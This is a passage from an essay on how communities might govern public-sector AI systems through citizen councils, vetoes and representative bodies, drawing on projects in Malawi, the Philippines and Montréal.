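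Mushkani and colleagues describe four levels of the right. At the lowest, people are consumers who can fill in a survey. The next three, in ascending order, are systems led by private companies, government control, and citizen control, which could involve jointly owned data and citizens' assemblies that oversee how organisations use AI. The order is slightly misleading, because citizen control usually needs government too. German works councils and Canada's wildlife boards, for example, get their power from a law or a treaty.

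Mushkani's thesis, *The urban right to AI*, turns the idea into duties for cities, including giving notice, providing documents people can understand and offering a way to challenge decisions. It also covers contract clauses that make approval expire. San Diego's annual vote on its plate readers suggests such clauses would help.

### Early trials in Malawi and the Philippines

*To be truly participative* describes two projects that try to run AI as a *commons*, a resource that a community owns and governs together. In Malawi, a team from New York University and local partners are building a system that lets people report crises by voice. They intend community councils to oversee its data, its updates and where it is used. In the Philippines, the team works with Kalinga State University on a collection of Indigenous knowledge that lets communities control how others digitise and use what they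 know. The piece contrasts this model with a *data trust*, in which trustees make decisions on a community's behalf.

Neither project has reported results showing whether the councils can overrule the developers or whether people are better off. So far the team has mostly learned about difficulties. In Malawi, travel, translation and paying participants cost more than a typical AI development budget. Gender, age and ethnicity affect who attends and whose opinion counts. Short-term grants may also run out while the system is still in use, leaving no one to govern it. The piece's author works on the projects and has reason to present them well, which makes these admissions more credible.

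The Philippine project may also be the easier test, because a community that owns a collection of knowledge can refuse to hand it over. The department already has the flooded households' records, so they have nothing comparable to withhold.

### Could a veto hurt other people?

A community body can use its power against people who have no vote in it. If residents of one district could set the rules for the whole repair fund, they could send most of the money to their own streets. The city can prevent this by fixing each district's share before any district council chooses an objective, but somebody then has to set the shares. The effects of other systems are harder to contain. If one neighbourhood bans plate readers, police may fail to find a car stolen in the next one. The neighbourhood's residents have good reason to limit how police watch them, but people next door also have a claim to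 be heard.

A community's veto can also harm minorities within it. Homeowners who hold most of the council's seats could veto a change that would help tenants. This would keep an unfair rule in place, although vetoes are sometimes defended as purely protective because they only stop things. The ordinance could require tenants' representatives to separately approve decisions that affect tenants, which would protect them but make deadlock more likely. A simpler protection is to let an arbitrator set aside a veto that leaves a group worse off without a good reason.

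Child welfare is the hardest case because investigated parents and children in danger are both affected by the tool without using it, and their interests can conflict. Parents have strong reasons to want a tool that flags fewer families, and young children can't sit on a board, so a veto held by parents alone would be hard to defend. A board would be more credible if it also included adults who had been in care and people the agency had failed to protect as children. I would still expect its members to disagree about how many wrongful investigations are acceptable to find one more child at risk.

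Discussion can narrow such disagreements but rarely ends them. In the Montréal studies in *The urban right to AI*, residents rated images of streets and agreed more about visible features than about social qualities such as inclusiveness. Structured discussion brought them closer on some criteria, but other differences remained. These participants were only judging pictures, and people with a home or a child at stake would probably find it harder to agree. The arrangement therefore needs a voting rule and an arbitrator from the start.

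### Is shared control too slow?

A family without a roof can't wait 30 days for a meeting about weights. This is a serious objection to requiring consent for individual decisions, but a much weaker one to requiring consent for the objective. The city could ask residents to approve an objective before the next flood season, along with an emergency version that puts the most dangerous homes first. The department could then use the emergency version as soon as the river rises. The trigger levels for Lake Ontario's dam work similarly.

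*To be truly participative* distinguishes decisions that need fast central action from those that only seem urgent to the people building the system. A vendor's release date is usually in the second group. Still, some delay is unavoidable. If a new version would correct a dangerous error, waiting 30 days could hurt people, and the department would have to use the emergency rule. A city that can't accept any delay should probably not give its council a veto over updates, though the council could still have a veto over the target.

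### What if a system affects millions of people?

A national benefits system may score two million strangers. They could not all meet, but they could have a representative body. The government could draw 100 claimants by lot, pay them and give them the power to approve the system's objective. In a purely random draw, a group that makes up 1% of claimants would have a 37% chance of getting no seat, so the government would need to reserve places for people whom the system treats differently, such as those with rare disabilities.

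Some decisions could also stay local. The national body might choose the target, while regional councils decide when a case needs a home visit. Regions could then respond to local conditions, but two people in the same situation could be treated differently because they live in different regions.

Large projects can involve many people. Elmqvist and colleagues point to a research effort that built translation systems for more than 30 African languages with help from contributors who had no formal training. But each group's work on its language added to a shared resource without reducing what other groups received. Claimants deciding who should face a fraud investigation would have a much harder task.

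A community veto makes least sense for a general-purpose chatbot with users and bystanders in almost every country. No council could speak for all of them, and one town should not decide what the rest of the world may use. The town could still bar its own agencies from using the chatbot to rank families or homes. For harms that extend beyond the town, people would have to rely on legislators and regulators, who are much further removed from those affected.
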